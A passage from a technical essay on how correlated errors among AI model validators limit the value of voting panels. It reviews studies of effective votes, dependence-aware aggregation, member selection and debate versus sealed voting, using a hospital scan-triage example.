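As the correlated panel grows, its majority becomes more reliable but its unanimous verdicts become less reliable. Nine validators all agree on only 13% of scans when they err independently, but they always agree when they follow the shared signal. About three quarters of unanimous verdicts therefore come from the shared signal, and nine votes based on it are no more reliable than one. With log-odds weights, the calculated odds that a unanimous verdict is right would be 4⁹, or 262,144, to 1, but the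 true odds are 5.6 to 1.

In this model, a split vote among nine validators is safer than a unanimous one, but only because the model assumes that either all validators follow the signal or none do, and that those scans are no harder than the rest. On real panels, hard cases tend to produce both splits and errors.

### Same correlation, different accuracy

The effective number of votes describes variance and does not reliably predict accuracy. The nine validators above have only 2.6 effective votes, yet they are right 92.6% of the time, compared with 89.6% for three independent validators.

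Where the shared errors fall matters as much as how many there are. In the next table, every validator is 80% accurate overall, and the last three panels all have an error correlation of 0.3, so they have the same effective number of votes at each panel size.

| How errors arise | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 89.6% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Shared signal on 30% of scans | 86.7% | 92.6% | 94% |
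| 45% of scans are hard (each validator 56% accurate), the rest certain | 81.3% | 83.9% | 100% |
| 23% of scans are misleading (each validator 40% accurate), the rest easy (92%) | 83.6% | 83.1% | 77% |

Each validator is still right slightly more than half the time on the hard scans, so a large enough panel will reach the correct answer by majority vote. On the misleading scans, each is right less than half the time, so adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and a very large panel is less accurate than a single member.

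Conversely, panels with different effective numbers can be equally accurate. Suppose each validator independently has a 30% chance of copying the signal. The correlation then falls to 0.09, and nine validators have 5.2 effective votes, twice as many as before. Yet their majority is still right 92.6% of the time, the same as when they all copied at once. The two kinds of copying lead to different accuracy only in larger panels. When the signal is wrong, each validator who copies independently is still right 70% × 80% = 56% of the time, so a large enough panel outvotes the error. *Bridging Dependence* (2026), which studies voters who copy an opinion leader in this way, shows that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows if the copying probability is below a threshold, which is 37.5% for validators that are 80% accurate.

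Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calculated how much a majority's accuracy can vary even with three voters. If each voter is 75% accurate and every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the majority can be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time. Independent voters would be right 84.4% of the time, so some correlated panels do better than independent ones. In the best case, out of 1,000 decisions, one voter errs alone on 450 and is outvoted, while all three err together on 100. In the worst case, exactly two voters err on 300 decisions, which is just enough to make the majority wrong, and all three never err together.

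Krishna Ladha's classic positive result from 1992, as Kaniovski summarizes it, is that Condorcet's theorem still holds for correlated votes if the average correlation stays below a bound, which becomes stricter as the jury grows. Pivato (2016), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, extends this to many other voting rules and again requires the average correlation to become small as the group becomes large. That requirement is plausible for an electorate in which each person is influenced by a few acquaintances, but much less plausible for language models if each new model resembles the existing ones as much as they resemble each other. Pivato also cites a result by Dietrich and List that fits such a panel better. If all voters rely on the same few unreliable sources, even an enormous group is no more reliable than those sources.

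Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) is about strategic voting, though papers on model panels sometimes cite it for the claim that correlation can make a group worse than its members. It shows that people who all want the right answer may still have a reason to vote against their own information, for instance because a vote matters only when the others are evenly split. This does not apply to validators that simply report their classification.

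### Nine models, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured how far language models depart from independence. The panel had nine models from seven families: two from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and on a third, AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. Each of these three datasets supplied 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and the most common human label counted as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the models picked the better of two chatbot answers and the right choice was fixed in advance.

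| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The majority beat the best single model only on MNLI, by two items out of 1,000. Identifying the best model requires labels, so it is fairer to compare the panel with a simulated panel of independent models. For the three language-inference datasets, Kohli grouped items into three levels of difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and recorded how often each model gave each answer at each level. Kohli then simulated votes with the same error rates but otherwise independent answers. On MNLI, the real panel fell 22 points short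 of the simulated one. Shared difficulty explained about 7% of that gap with three levels and 13.5% with ten. Human disagreement is only a rough guide to which items are hard for models, so more of the gap could come from items that are hard for models but not for people.

All nine models agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 290 of these, or 90.9%. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of the unanimous answers would have been wrong instead of 9.1%. When the models disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time, so unanimous answers were still more reliable, but far less so than they would have been with independent errors.

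Using models from different companies reduced the correlation only slightly. It was about 0.44 within each of the two families that had two members and averaged 0.39 between families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective number to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same items. However, two same-family pairs are too few to measure the effect of a shared developer, and on RewardBench the gap between within-family and between-family correlation was larger, at 0.11.

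Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46, lowered the effective number to 1.94, and reduced the majority's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. This fits Althoubi's finding that a single model's wrong answers match each other more often when it reasons. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels, or adding randomness to the answers had almost no effect.

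Better aggregation methods brought little improvement. Weighting each model by its measured accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three datasets. Dawid–Skene gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI, about a tenth of the gap to the accuracy expected if errors were independent, but lost 1.3 on MNLI. Kohli concludes that the correlated inputs limit accuracy whichever algorithm combines them.

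The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The models' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, so with accuracy as the weight, any five models outweigh the other four, and the weights could not have overturned an outright majority even if errors had been independent. Another form of weighting, giving the best model all the weight, would have gained 6.5 points on SNLI, almost half of the gap. Correlation clearly limits what a panel can achieve, but these tests do not show that the limit is as low as the accuracy of a plain majority vote.

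### How solid the figure of two votes is

The most obvious objection is that some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, since the most common label is not always the only reasonable one. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. All nine models were "wrong" on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these came from the most disputed third. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer.

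Ambiguity cannot explain most of the result, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67. The figure was lowest on RewardBench, where the answers are fixed in advance.

The comparison with people is less convincing. Kohli estimates that human annotators provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. But each human panel consists of ten labels drawn at random from the pool for each item, as if annotators were interchangeable. This breaks up any habits that particular people share across items, so it probably makes humans look more independent than they are. Another weakness is that the human pool also defines the right answers.

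Newer models have superseded the nine that Kohli tested, and their errors may be more or less correlated. In a larger follow-up, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave items from the same three language-inference datasets to 32 models in September. They found 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, which imply average correlations between 0.43 and 0.49. A different panel of 32 had 1.68 effective votes on a separate task, judging whether online comments are toxic. Going from nine models to 32 added nothing by this measure.

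Li and colleagues also show that the number depends on the panel's purpose. The same 32 models are equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen annotators when the aim is to reproduce the full spread of human labels (for example, 60% for one answer and 40% for another), and to between 4.2 and 6.5 when the aim is variety in how the models deviate from those labels. The figure of two votes therefore summarizes right and wrong answers on particular tasks, and a hospital would have to measure its own panel on its own scans.

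### Why models from different makers err alike

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the problem on a much larger scale, with over 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Hugging Face's with 349 models and Stanford's Helm with 71. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two wrong answers matched. On Helm, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

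The rate at which two models make the same mistake when both are wrong doesn't show how often they fail together, so it isn't a measure of error correlation. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match because there is only one wrong answer to give. The random baseline also favors the hypothesis of shared errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract independent guessers too.

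Comparing pairs of models is more informative, since the tempting options are the same for every pair. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company matched 6.6 points more often than others, and two with the same underlying architecture matched 7.6 points more often. Models of similar size also made more similar errors. On Helm, which lacks consistent data on architecture and size, models from the same company matched only 2.2 points more often.

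In Kim and colleagues' regression, when two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers on Helm match about 13 percentage points more often, even after controlling for whether the same company made both. On Hugging Face, they match about 5 points more often. A hospital that picks the most accurate validators may therefore also be picking the ones whose remaining errors overlap most.

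One explanation is that accurate models no longer make errors from ignorance, which scatter over many wrong answers, and still get wrong the questions that mislead everyone. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same error, and this happens more often with good models.

Engineers met the same problem with ordinary software decades earlier. To make critical systems safer, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote. The proposal followed Condorcet's reasoning and assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this with 27 students at two universities, who each wrote a program to decide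 from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and eight programs failed at once on two of them.

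Drawing the students from two universities made little difference, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but fails when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. The mistakes seem to have come from the problem itself, and the students also named similar parts of it as the hardest. Knight and Leveson caution that their result concerns one small program and does not show that voting is useless, only that it may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

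### Why a panel of small models can still do well

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict all this. It found that a panel of three smaller models from different companies judged other models' answers better than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. On three sets of factual questions, it measured how well the panel and GPT-4 each agreed with human judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.

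| Agreement with human judges | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Average panel member | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 by a wide margin on Natural Questions, but GPT-4 was an unusually weak judge for this task. The judges only had to check whether an answer contained the information in a reference answer, and Verga and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 relied too much on its own background knowledge. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel did slightly better than its own best member on two datasets and slightly worse on the third.

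That is close to what Kohli found on MNLI, where the nine models averaged 67.5%, the best reached 71.8% and the majority vote reached 72.0%. In both studies the panel clearly beat its average member and roughly matched its best. The two papers reach opposite verdicts largely because one emphasizes how the panel compares with a weak single judge, while the other emphasizes how it compares with the best judge and with an ideal panel whose members err independently. On SNLI, where one model was far ahead of the rest, the vote diluted that model's advantage.

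Voting removes errors peculiar to one model, such as a preference for its own writing, but leaves errors that most of the models share. Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy that each judge assigned to various models with the accuracy that humans assigned. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel, the smallest of any judge, and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best or which has an odd bias.

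### How correlated panels fail

A unanimous error is the hardest failure to notice because the votes show no disagreement. For an outpatient scan with a 5% base rate, three independent votes for bleeding gave a posterior of 77%. If the validators follow the shared signal described above on 30% of scans, the same three votes give only 32%, and nine unanimous votes give 23%. Some systems rely on unanimity, such as the committees of models tested in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), which accept database code only if every member approves it. Adding a member can only make such a committee stricter, but members that share a blind spot will all approve the same faulty code.

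The share of errors missed this way depends on the panel. In the shared-signal model with nine validators, about 80% of the majority's errors are unanimous. On MNLI, 29 of the real panel's 280 majority errors were unanimous, or about 10%. The models disagreed on most of the items the majority got wrong, but they disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items overall, including many the majority got right.

Near-copies can take over a vote completely when weights are estimated from agreement, but they also cause trouble when weights are not set that way. If two of three validators are identical, they form a majority on every case and the third never changes the result. In a larger panel, a copy merely adds nothing. With four independent validators that are each 80% accurate and a coin to break ties, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. A fifth independent validator raises this to 94.2%, but a copy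 of one of the four leaves it at 89.6%. Copies can be hard to recognize from their names. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Shared leniency can make a panel fail even when its members' errors are uncorrelated for a given true answer. When each validator misses most faults, a majority vote misses even more, as with the slow-to-alarm systems earlier. The fourteen models that judged programming feedback were lenient in this way, and they also tended to miss the same faults. Kim and colleagues' results suggest this is partly because models tend to accept mistakes they would have made themselves, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from their own company.

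Finally, adding validators can lower accuracy. In the panel with misleading scans, this happened because the additional votes reinforced the wrong answer. Kaniovski proves that, under one model of correlated voting, enlarging a jury can lower its accuracy until it reaches a certain size and raise it after that. Extra votes may also have lowered accuracy on MNLI, where removing any one of six of the nine models made the majority more accurate. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose own accuracy was about average for the panel but whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o. That gain is barely distinguishable from chance (95% interval 0.1 to 2.6 points), even before accounting for its being the largest of nine comparisons. Still, there is no reason to pay for a model's vote if the panel is just as accurate without it.

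## Reducing or correcting for correlation

When validators make the same errors, a hospital can give redundant votes less weight or choose validators whose errors overlap less. Reweighting works with the existing validators but requires good estimates of how their errors overlap.

### Weights that discount redundancy

Suppose validators A, B and C are each right 80% of the time, and the two possible answers are equally likely. A's and B's errors have a correlation of 0.9, while C errs independently of both. Since A and B usually make the same errors, each should get less weight than C.

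The discounts come from the error-correlation matrix, a table of the error correlations between all pairs of validators, with 1 where a validator meets itself. Multiplying the inverse of this matrix by a column of ones gives the weights. Put another way, each validator's own weight, plus every other validator's weight times its error correlation with that validator, must add up to 1. For A, this means

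weight of A + 0.9 × weight of B = 1.

A and B are interchangeable, so each gets the same weight, 1/1.9, or about 0.53. Together they count as 1.05 votes, and C counts as 1. Among all weights with the same total, these make the panel's weighted error vary least from scan to scan.

Multiplying each validator's log-odds weight of 1.39 by its discount gives a new posterior.

| Votes | Share of scans | How often the majority is right | Posterior for the majority's answer, full weights | Same, discounted weights |
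|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 66.4% | 94.5% | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| A and B against C | 30.4% | 51.6% | 80% | 51.8% |
| C and one near-copy against the other | 3.2% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The discounts don't change any decisions here, because any two validators still outvote the third, but they do change the posterior. On almost a third of scans, the near-copies outvote C. Their answer on these scans is barely better than a coin toss, yet full weights give it a probability of 80%, so a hospital that escalates uncertain scans could fail to escalate them.

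On other panels, the discounts do change decisions. With the discounts, C should overrule A and B if it is right more than 81% of the time, compared with 94.1% at full weights. In another example, a panel has three exact copies of one validator and two independent validators, all 80% accurate. A majority vote always follows the copies, so it is right 80% of the time. Counting the copies as one vote raises this to 89.6%.

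When validators differ in accuracy, their weights can be computed from the covariances of their errors, which reflect both how often each validator errs and how much the errors overlap. *JudgeMoE* (2026) used such weights as a baseline, and they did best among the rules that keep the same weights for every case.

A few cases can change these weights drastically. Suppose the hospital has 50 labelled scans, each validator errs on ten of them, and A and B err together on nine. Only two scans then distinguish A from B, one that only A got wrong and one that only B got wrong. If C shares two errors with each of them, as independence predicts, the weights are 0.53 for A and B and 1 for C. If C also erred on the scan that A got wrong and B got right, so that it shared three errors with A, the formula would give A a weight of 0 and B a weight of 1. With slightly worse luck, A's weight would be negative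 and its votes would count in reverse.

Larger panels have more correlations to estimate, with 36 for nine validators. The hospital can reduce the effect of estimation errors by pulling all the estimated correlations towards their average, which makes the weights more equal, and by ruling out negative weights. It can also treat validators that are obvious copies of each other as one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested weights from the inverse correlation matrix on its panel of nine language models. These weights beat a majority vote by 0.4 points on MNLI, 0.7 on SNLI and 1.4 on RewardBench, but trailed it by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI. Estimation error may not be the only reason. A weak model that errs where the others are right has a low error correlation with them, so weighting by correlation alone can give it a large weight despite its poor accuracy.

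### Modelling pairs of votes

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, by Krishnakumar Balasubramanian and colleagues, builds the dependence into the probability of the votes themselves. Ising models come from physics, where they describe how neighbouring magnets align. Applied to a panel, the model assumes that for a given true answer,

log-odds that a validator votes "bleeding" = h + the sum of W over the other validators that vote "bleeding".

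Each validator has its own h, its tendency to vote "bleeding" when all the others vote "clear". Each pair of validators has its own coupling, W. Pairs with a positive coupling tend to vote "bleeding" together, and pairs with a negative coupling tend not to. If every coupling is zero, the votes are independent.

Both h and W can depend on the true answer. Write Δh and ΔW for their values on scans with bleeding minus their values on clear scans. Bayes' rule then gives

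log posterior odds = constant + Δh for each vote for bleeding + ΔW for each pair of votes for bleeding.

If the couplings are the same on both kinds of scan, every ΔW is zero and the best rule is still a weighted vote, with the dependence affecting only the sizes of the weights and the constant. For near-copies A and B, the exact weight is 0.52 times the usual log-odds weight, almost the same as the 0.53 from the correlation matrix.

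Treating correlated votes as independent can reverse a verdict. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a panel in which validators 1 and 3 usually vote alike, and validator 2 rarely votes "positive" together with either of them. On one case, 2 and 3 vote "positive" and 1 votes "negative". Assuming independence gives a 96.8% probability that the case is positive, even with the correct error rates for each validator. The true probability is 3.8%. However, that pattern occurs in only about 0.25% of cases. Over all eight possible patterns, modelling the dependence raises accuracy from 83.8% to 86.2%.

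When validators' votes are correlated differently on scans with bleeding than on clear scans, no weighted vote is optimal, because the amount of agreement is also evidence. In an extreme case, each of nine validators votes by tossing its own fair coin on clear scans, but all nine follow a single shared toss on scans with bleeding. Each validator votes "bleeding" half the time on both kinds of scan, so its vote alone is uninformative and its log-odds weight is zero. But the nine always agree on scans with bleeding and agree on only 0.4% of clear ones. If half of all scans show bleeding, a rule that calls "bleeding" whenever the panel is unanimous, even if all nine vote "clear", is right 99.8% of the time.

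Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the votes align strongly but imperfectly. As the panel grows, the best rule's error rate falls to zero, while a rule that assumes independence can do no better than always guessing the more common answer. They also prove that a gap between the two rules remains when each validator is somewhat better than chance.

Real validators are unlikely to behave like the coin-tossers, but a milder version of that behavior is plausible. Suppose two validators each flag 60% of bleeds and 10% of clear scans. They flag exactly the same bleeds, but their false alarms are independent. Two flags then multiply the odds of bleeding by 0.6/0.01 = 60, rather than by 36 as they would if the validators were fully independent, and a flag from only one validator shows that the scan is clear.

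Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their models on the votes of six language models, including two versions each of Claude and Llama 4. The language models judged whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a news summary is correct. All the methods estimated their parameters from unlabelled votes.

| Accuracy | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
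| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising model, same couplings for both answers | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, different couplings | 90% | 79% | 68% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues report similar gains with a larger panel in a conference poster. The model with separate couplings for each answer beat the weighted vote by 9.2 points on relevance, 9.8 on toxicity and 6.4 on summaries. But the simpler Ising model did slightly better on summaries, with 80.6% against 80.1%. The model with separate couplings has twice as many of them to estimate, and the summary task had the least data. Neither set of results includes the best single model, so it is unclear whether a user who knew which model was best would have needed the panel.

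### Separating quality from shared tastes

Some shared errors come from a bias that many validators share, such as a preference for long answers. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) calls such influences confounders and treats each validator's score as a mixture of the answer's true quality, one or more confounders, and noise.

The method starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows which validators' scores remain correlated when the other validators' scores are held fixed. It splits this inverse matrix into a part with few non-zero entries, which represents links between particular validators, and a part that represents a small number of hidden factors affecting many validators at once. One of these factors should be quality.

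Zhao and colleagues offer two ways to find the quality factor. CARE-SVD assumes that quality is the factor behind the strongest shared variation among validators, and weights each validator by how closely it follows that factor. CARE-Tensor sorts the validators into three groups that seem independent once the hidden factors are fixed, then separates the factors using how all three groups vary together. This resembles the earlier calculation that recovered three validators' accuracies from their agreement rates.

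They tested both on panels of 11 to 20 small open models. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The headline 26.8% reduction is relative to majority voting on one dataset. Compared with the best rival method on each dataset, the reduction ranged from 3% to 25%.

The other six datasets had two answer options. CivilComments is about toxicity, and in the rest the task is to pick which of two texts people rated better or safer.

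| Accuracy | Majority vote | Best rival method | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat a majority vote on all six, by 3 to 21 points. CARE-SVD did worse than a majority vote on three of them. A user without labels would not know which version to choose.

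The evidence that the method isolates a preference for length is mixed. On a set of peer reviews, one of the confounders had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, but the corresponding correlation on PKU-SAFER was only 0.12.

A deeper difficulty is telling which hidden factor is quality. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026), who also worked on CARE, prove that in a simple model where quality and a confounder affect the scores equally strongly, no number of scores is enough to tell the two apart. If length affected validators' scores more than quality did, CARE-SVD would select length, because it picks the strongest factor. In *VoirDire*'s tests, both versions of CARE did worse than a majority vote on two of the six classification and preference datasets, LIAR2 and MT-Bench.

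Their alternative is an experiment in which they rewrite some answers to change the length or formatting while trying to preserve the content, and the same validators score both versions. Any change that the validators' scores share then comes mostly from the confounder, so the method reduces the influence of validators and combinations of validators that react to the rewrites. It had the best result on 11 of 12 datasets, beating the strongest competing method by up to 5.3 points of accuracy, but it uses a validation set to choose the rewrites and settings. A hospital could try something similar by changing a scan's contrast in ways that leave any bleeding visible.

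### How far these gains contradict the two-vote result

*Nine Judges* found that the standard methods close at most 11% of the gap between a majority vote and independent voting. The Ising models closed a larger share. On relevance, they raised accuracy from 80% with a majority vote to 90%. Independent voting could not have exceeded 100%, so they closed at least half of the gap. By the same reasoning, they closed at least 32% of the gap on toxicity and 20% on summaries. A different choice of baseline therefore can't explain the disagreement between the two sets of results.

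Different methods explain part of it. The 11% figure is for accuracy weights and Dawid–Skene, which both assume independence. The inverse-correlation weights closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but Kohli set them aside as unstable. Kohli did not test the Ising models or CARE, and argued instead that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel that has only about two. That seems too strong, because highly dependent votes can still identify the answer almost perfectly, as they do in the coin-tossing panel.

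The panels and tasks also differ. Kohli's models were about equally accurate on MNLI, where many labels are debatable. CARE's panels contained much weaker models, whose majority vote on Chatbot Arena was barely better than guessing, so there was more room for improvement. Some of CARE's gains may also come from discounting bad validators rather than handling shared errors. Modelling dependence doesn't always help. When Rozza and colleagues allowed for shared wrong answers, accuracy did not improve.

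A direct test would be to run the newer methods on the tasks Kohli used. Li and colleagues have published the votes of 32 models on three of those datasets, so this would not require new model queries. Even a method that did well would have trouble with unanimous errors, which usually look like easy cases.

### Choosing members for what they add

Panel members can also be chosen to avoid redundancy from the start. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, choose members by mutual information, which measures how much knowing the votes reduces uncertainty about the answer. Their procedure starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the model whose vote most reduces the remaining uncertainty. If errors were independent, this would amount to picking the most accurate models.

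They also calculate how far adding validators can reduce errors. In their model, each validator errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and these scores are correlated across validators. If every validator is 80% accurate and the correlation is 0.55, the average they found on medical questions, even an infinitely large panel errs in 12.8% of cases.

They tested the procedure on true-or-false versions of questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and from MMLU.

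| Error rate | Most accurate models | Models chosen for added information |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, five members | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| MMLU, four members | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| MMLU, six members | 14.9% | 14.1% |

The gains are consistent but small. On the medical questions, the best single model erred about 17% of the time. Five models chosen for accuracy did no better, and the more careful selection lowered the error rate by less than a percentage point. On film reviews, where the models' errors were even more strongly correlated, selection made little difference.

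Choosing models simply because they disagree works poorly. On the medical questions, a rule that rewarded accuracy but penalized agreement selected models with 66% and 67% accuracy as its second and third choices, although much better models were available. Good models agree partly because they are right, so penalizing agreement also penalizes accuracy. Turkmen and colleagues' procedure instead selected strong models from several companies.

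Their method needs labelled cases, and it stores how often each pattern of votes occurs with each answer. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, more than the 8,000 MMLU cases available for the estimates. With all thirteen models, the error rate rose to about 17%.

Li and colleagues found that replacing at most two members in panels of five or seven of the most accurate models raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and the diversity of errors by 25% to 56%. The models removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The researchers searched for panels that did better on these measures, so luck may account for some of the small gains in accuracy.

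### Which kinds of variety help

Using models from several providers reduces correlation somewhat. *Nine Judges* found only a small difference in error correlation within and between model families. Turkmen and colleagues found a larger one. On the medical questions, their hidden-score correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. On MMLU, they were about 0.8 within a family and 0.6 to 0.7 between families. In Balasubramanian and colleagues' larger panel, the average coupling on toxicity was 0.30 between models from different providers and 0.44 to 0.57 within a provider. On relevance, the difference was small.

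None of these studies varied only the training data, so they cannot show how much separate data would help. Giving validators different kinds of input should in principle help with errors that come from the input itself, but none of the studies did this either. A validator that reads the patient's notes instead of the scan cannot mistake a speck of calcium for blood, though it may also be unable to detect a small bleed.

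There is slightly more evidence for mixing methods. Zhao and colleagues supplemented their panel of language models with simple programs that check answers for features such as structure, readability and factuality. With eight of these programs, CARE's error on a set of question-answering feedback was 15.2% lower than that of a majority vote. But CARE's error was already 11% lower than the majority vote's in the main test, which did not use the programs, and the experiment does not isolate what they contributed. GPT-4o also wrote the programs, so they may share some of its weaknesses.

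A weak but independent check can be useful even if it never changes a decision, because it can identify the cases on which a panel is least reliable. Suppose a panel's errors overlap so completely that it amounts to one validator with 80% accuracy, and the hospital adds an independent rule-based check that is right 75% of the time. The hospital should still use the panel's answer whenever the two disagree. But that answer is right 92% of the time when they agree, which happens on 65% of scans, and only 57% when they disagree.

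### Keeping votes sealed

Votes are sealed if no validator sees another's answer before giving its own. Many systems instead use multi-agent debate, in which language models read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a simple majority of sealed answers, using five copies of the same model on seven benchmarks.

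| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model answering alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority of five sealed answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Every model sees all answers, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Every model sees all answers, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The sealed vote won on average with both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. For Qwen, the sealed vote's lead comes entirely from arithmetic, where it was right 99% of the time and the debate with the best average was right 76% of the time. On the other six benchmarks, the sealed vote averaged 73.2% and that debate 73.4%. For Llama, the sealed vote stayed about two points ahead without arithmetic.

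Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each participant treats the answers it sees as evidence and shifts its belief towards them. Correct and incorrect answers shift beliefs in proportion to how common they are, so the average belief in the right answer is not expected to change. Average accuracy in their experiments did stay roughly constant from round to round.

Debate can still make the final vote worse by making the answers more alike. Suppose three independent validators are each right 80% of the time, so that their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If discussion leads them all to adopt the answer of one randomly chosen member, each is still right 80% of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80%. If they all adopt the majority's answer, each becomes 89.6% accurate, but the panel gains nothing over a sealed vote. To do better, they have to give each other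 good reasons to change their answers, such as by pointing out a bleed that the others overlooked.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a competing theory by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote. When Choi and colleagues assigned copies of a model different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate reached up to 84.2% on professional medicine questions, compared with 82.4% for the sealed vote. This approach did worse on mathematics. Different roles also do not give a model different knowledge, so these experiments provide little evidence about validators that have different information.

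Discussion also destroys evidence about which cases are uncertain. Among independent validators, a split vote is much less reliable than a unanimous one. If discussion always settles on the majority's answer, every vote becomes unanimous, and the hospital can no longer tell which cases were split. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) warns that debating models can reinforce one another until they all agree on a wrong answer, and *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes how correct minority views can be lost in this way. A hospital that wants its validators to discuss difficult scans should therefore record their sealed votes first and calculate the posterior from those.

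## When to send a case to a human expert

Reviewing a case takes an expert's time, and the expert can also be wrong. Escalation is therefore worthwhile only when the expected loss from the best automatic decision is greater than the combined expected loss from the expert's time and errors.

### Deriving the rule from costs

Chow (1970) studied classifiers that may decline to answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes the framework that grew out of this work, in which declining carries a fixed penalty c and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. A classifier that is right with probability q has an expected penalty of 1−q if it answers, so it should answer only if q is at least 1−c. If the penalty for declining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

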